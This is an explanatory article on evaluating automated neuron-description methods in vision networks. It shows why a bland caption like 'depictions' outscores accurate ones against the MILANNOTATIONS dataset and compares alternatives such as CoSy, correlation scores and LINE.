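| | All | 0.139 | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.250 | 0.122 |
| BERTScore | 1 | 0.843 | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.851 | 0.839 |
| | 2 | 0.847 | 0.835 | 0.848 | 0.860 | 0.847 |
| | 3 | 0.852 | 0.844 | 0.852 | 0.858 | 0.849 |
| | 4 | 0.846 | 0.837 | 0.854 | 0.848 | 0.850 |
| | All | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.849 | 0.854 | 0.848 |

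On average, Describe-and-Dissect scored higher than MILAN, and MILAN scored higher than CLIP-Dissect, on CLIP similarity and BERTScore. On mpnet the order was reversed. Some of the gaps are also very small, such as Describe-and-Dissect's lead of 0.007 over MILAN on CLIP similarity. If the difference between their scores had a standard deviation of 0.05 across units, the standard error for 103 units would be about 0.005, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

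The word "depictions" scores better than all three programs in 10 of the 12 comparisons within a layer. Describe-and-Dissect scores best in the other two, both in layer 4. On mpnet and BERTScore, the word is closer to the human captions than those captions are to each other. Its mpnet score hardly changes from layer to layer, so the score seems to depend more on the word than on the units.

The researchers attribute the result to noise and disagreement. The three captions for a unit often have little in common, so the highest-scoring description is generic enough to be close to all of them. They conclude that MILANNOTATIONS is unreliable as ground truth for comparing methods. They don't explain how they found the word "depictions". If they tried many words on the same 103 units, its score would somewhat overestimate how well it would do on new units, but its lead on mpnet is probably too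 large for this to explain.

### Why a bland word can beat a correct caption

The vectors of short captions tend to point partly in the same direction, whatever the captions are about. A word whose vector lies along this direction is moderately similar to every caption. A specific caption is very similar to captions with the same theme but much less similar to the others.

Suppose unit 1335 responds to any long, thin shape, and a program correctly captions it "elongated shapes". The table shows invented cosine similarities comparing this caption and "depictions" with the unit's three human captions.

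| Program's caption | "long, thin objects" | "brown snakes" | "chains, poles and animals" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "elongated shapes" | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| "depictions" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The correct caption loses because only one worker described the shape. If all three had done so, it would have averaged 0.85.

The numbers come from a simple model. Let $c$ be the cosine between two captions with unrelated themes, here 0.25. A word that lies exactly along the shared direction has a cosine of $\sqrt{c}$ with every caption. A specific caption has an average cosine of $c + (1-c)t$, where $t$ is the average match between its theme and the themes of the human captions, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The specific caption wins only if

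$$t > \frac{\sqrt{c}}{1+\sqrt{c}}$$

When $c$ is 0.25, $t$ has to exceed 0.33. In the example, the match is 0.8 with one worker and 0 with the other two, so $t$ is only 0.27. If unrelated captions had a cosine of zero, any match would beat the bland word. The bland word therefore wins both because people disagree and because the embeddings give unrelated captions a cosine above zero.

The mpnet score of "depictions" also gives a rough chance baseline for the human captions. The average cosine over all pairs of captions equals the squared length of their average vector, and no single word can have an average cosine greater than that length. Since "depictions" averages 0.25, the average over all pairs must be at least 0.25², or about 0.06. Nearly all of these pairs come from different units, so chance accounts for about half or more of the 0.12 similarity between captions of the same unit.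 If distance is measured as one minus the cosine, Krippendorff's alpha is at most about 0.07. This calculation assumes that the published score is an average over all three captions of each unit.

### Are the captions or the measures at fault?

An alpha this low may mean that workers noticed different things, or that mpnet scores related phrases, such as "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes", as dissimilar. All three measures ranked Describe-and-Dissect above MILAN on output units, where class names replace workers' captions. This suggests that the measures are more reliable when the reference is clear.

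However, a smaller experiment in the same paper shows that measures can disagree even then. Describe-and-Dissect uses a language model to summarise what several image captions have in common. The researchers tried three language models on 26 output units and compared the results with the class names:

| Language model | Cosine, CLIP | Cosine, mpnet | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.638 | 0.140 | 0.817 |
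| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.761 | 0.451 | 0.834 |
| LLaMA2 | 0.741 | 0.473 | 0.811 |

The LLaMA2 version ranks first on mpnet and last on BERTScore. With only 26 units, some of this could be chance, but annotator disagreement can't be the cause. In another experiment, the researchers call CLIP similarity a stronger indicator than mpnet for generated captions. They cite the MILANNOTATIONS appendix as support, but the appendix doesn't test which measure is better.

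The results are a good reason not to rank programs by their average text similarity to MILANNOTATIONS. The captions may still contain useful information about the units, so another way of using them might work.

### Would a baseline, a filter or more annotators help?

Subtracting the score of "depictions" from each program's score would make all the averages negative here, but it would not change their order, because every average would fall by the same amount. The word is still useful as a minimum standard, since a score below it is no evidence that a program's captions describe anything specific about the units.

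A better correction would use a different baseline for each program. Researchers could score every caption against the human captions of its own unit, then against those of other units, and subtract the second average from the first. "Depictions" would get zero. In the example, "elongated shapes" would get 0.20, because it averages 0.45 with the captions of its own unit and 0.25 with those of other units. Anyone could calculate this from the published dataset. The drawback is that a correct caption would score lower if many other units had the same theme, since it would match their captions too.

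Keeping only units on which people agree is less promising, because the researchers had already done so. They required two of a unit's three captions to have a CLIP similarity above 0.81, but this filter is weak, since the average similarity on the selected units was only 0.788. If unrelated captions exceeded the threshold 20% of the time and the three pairs were independent, about half of all units would pass by chance (1 − 0.8³).

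A stricter filter would remove many of the units that are hard to describe, so a program that described them well would get no credit. It could also keep units for which all three workers wrote something vague, such as "animals", and programs that write vague captions would score well on those.

More annotators would make each program's average more precise, but "depictions" would keep its lead because a specific caption that matches a third of the annotators would still match a third of a larger group. Scoring each caption only against the closest human caption would help more. In the example, "elongated shapes" would then beat "depictions" by 0.85 to 0.50. Adding annotators would also help under this scoring. If each had a one-in-three chance of naming the right theme, at least one would do so 70% of the time in a group of three and 98% of the time in a group of ten. But a program could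 also score well by matching one careless caption.

The Describe-and-Dissect paper includes another test that a constant caption would almost certainly fail. The researchers captioned the units in one layer of a ResNet-50. For each class in three other image collections, they picked the unit whose caption was closest to the class name and measured how well its activation separated that class from the rest. Describe-and-Dissect scored 0.70 to 0.74 and MILAN 0.59 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If every unit had the caption "depictions", all of them would tie for every class. The researchers average the results of tied units, so the score would be the average over all units, probably close to 0.5.

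### Scoring a caption against the unit itself

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, object to reference captions more generally. They argue that using them assumes each unit has one correct description, which may not be true of polysemantic units or units that respond to patterns without a name. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, point out that human captions describe only the images that activate a unit most strongly. Both teams prefer to test a caption against the unit's activations.

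CoSy, short for "concept synthesis", does this with generated images:

1. A text-to-image model, by default Stable Diffusion XL, generates a set of pictures from the caption.
2. The network processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs. The unit's activation map for each image is averaged to give one number.
3. A score compares the two sets of activations.

Kopf and colleagues use two scores, AUC and MAD. AUC is the share of pairs of generated and control images in which the generated image activates the unit more. It is 0.5 at chance and 1 at best. MAD is the difference between the average activations for generated and control images, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

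If the control activations are 0, 1, 2 and 5, and the generated pictures give activations of 3 and 6, then 3 is higher than three of the controls and 6 is higher than all four, so AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. The generated pictures average 4.5 and the controls average 2. Dividing the difference by the controls' standard deviation, 2.16, gives a MAD of 1.16.

To check the method, Kopf and colleagues tested output units from four networks with both correct and randomly chosen class names. The average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 for correct names and 0.44 to 0.49 for random ones. The caption "Depictions" would produce the same kind of pictures for every unit, so it would probably score about as badly as a random name.

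They then compared three programs on 50 hidden units from each of six networks. MILAN's AUC was between 0.44 and 0.65, while CLIP-Dissect's was between 0.78 and 0.95 and INVERT's was between 0.73 and 0.96.

### Judgements and errors that come back in

Kopf and colleagues think errors by the image generator probably contributed a good deal to MILAN's low scores. MILAN's captions included "white areas", "nothing" and "similar patterns", which are hard to turn into a picture. The caption "white areas" could be correct for a unit and still score poorly if the generated pictures show something else.

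Researchers also have to choose the wording of the prompt, the control images and the score. Close-up prompts worked well for ImageNet, while more general ones suited Places365. On three of the six networks, INVERT beat CLIP-Dissect when scored by AUC but lost to it when scored by MAD.

CoSy also has difficulty detecting captions that are too specific. To illustrate the general problem, Oikarinen and colleagues use six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that responds to all pets. Recall is the share of activating images that the caption fits, and precision is the share of fitting images that activate the unit. IoU, the overlap score from Network Dissection, combines both and here counts images instead of pixels.

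| Caption | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For a unit that responds to pets, recall can't distinguish the caption "pet" from the broader "animal". Precision and CoSy both fail to distinguish "pet" from the narrower "dog". CoSy fails because generated pictures of dogs would activate the unit about as strongly as pictures of assorted pets.

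To see how common this problem is, Oikarinen and colleagues took correct concepts for units in image and language models and randomly removed half of each concept's positive labels. A good measure should then give a lower score. The kind of AUC that CoSy uses fell noticeably for only 53% of units, and MAD for 60%. The correlation between activations and labels fell noticeably for 99%.

Computing a correlation requires a person or a model to judge whether the concept appears in each image. People still disagree about this, as in the ticking study by Oikarinen and colleagues, and models such as SigLIP make mistakes.

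### What recent evaluations use

Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 seem to have mostly stopped using MILANNOTATIONS rather than correcting for disagreement in it. For example, *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) mentions the dataset as MILAN's training data but evaluates its own program with CoSy and correlations based on SigLIP. The table gives its averages for 100 units from each of three networks.

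| Network | Score | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | AUC | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| | Correlation | 0.081 | 0.033 | 0.048 | 0.066 |
| ResNet18, Places365 | AUC | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| | Correlation | 0.051 | 0.029 | 0.020 | 0.064 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | AUC | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| | Correlation | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.057 |

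The ranking of the methods again depends on the score. On the ImageNet network, Describe-and-Dissect has the lowest AUC but the second-highest correlation. On both Places365 networks, LINE has the highest AUC, while Describe-and-Dissect has the highest correlation.

LINE may have an advantage on AUC because it chooses captions by nearly the same test that CoSy later uses to score them. A language model proposes a concept, Stable Diffusion XL generates five pictures of it, and LINE records how strongly they activate the unit. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a more general concept, LINE returns the concept whose pictures produced the highest average activation. Some of its lead could come from concepts whose generated pictures activate the unit strongly even if ordinary photographs of the same concept do not.
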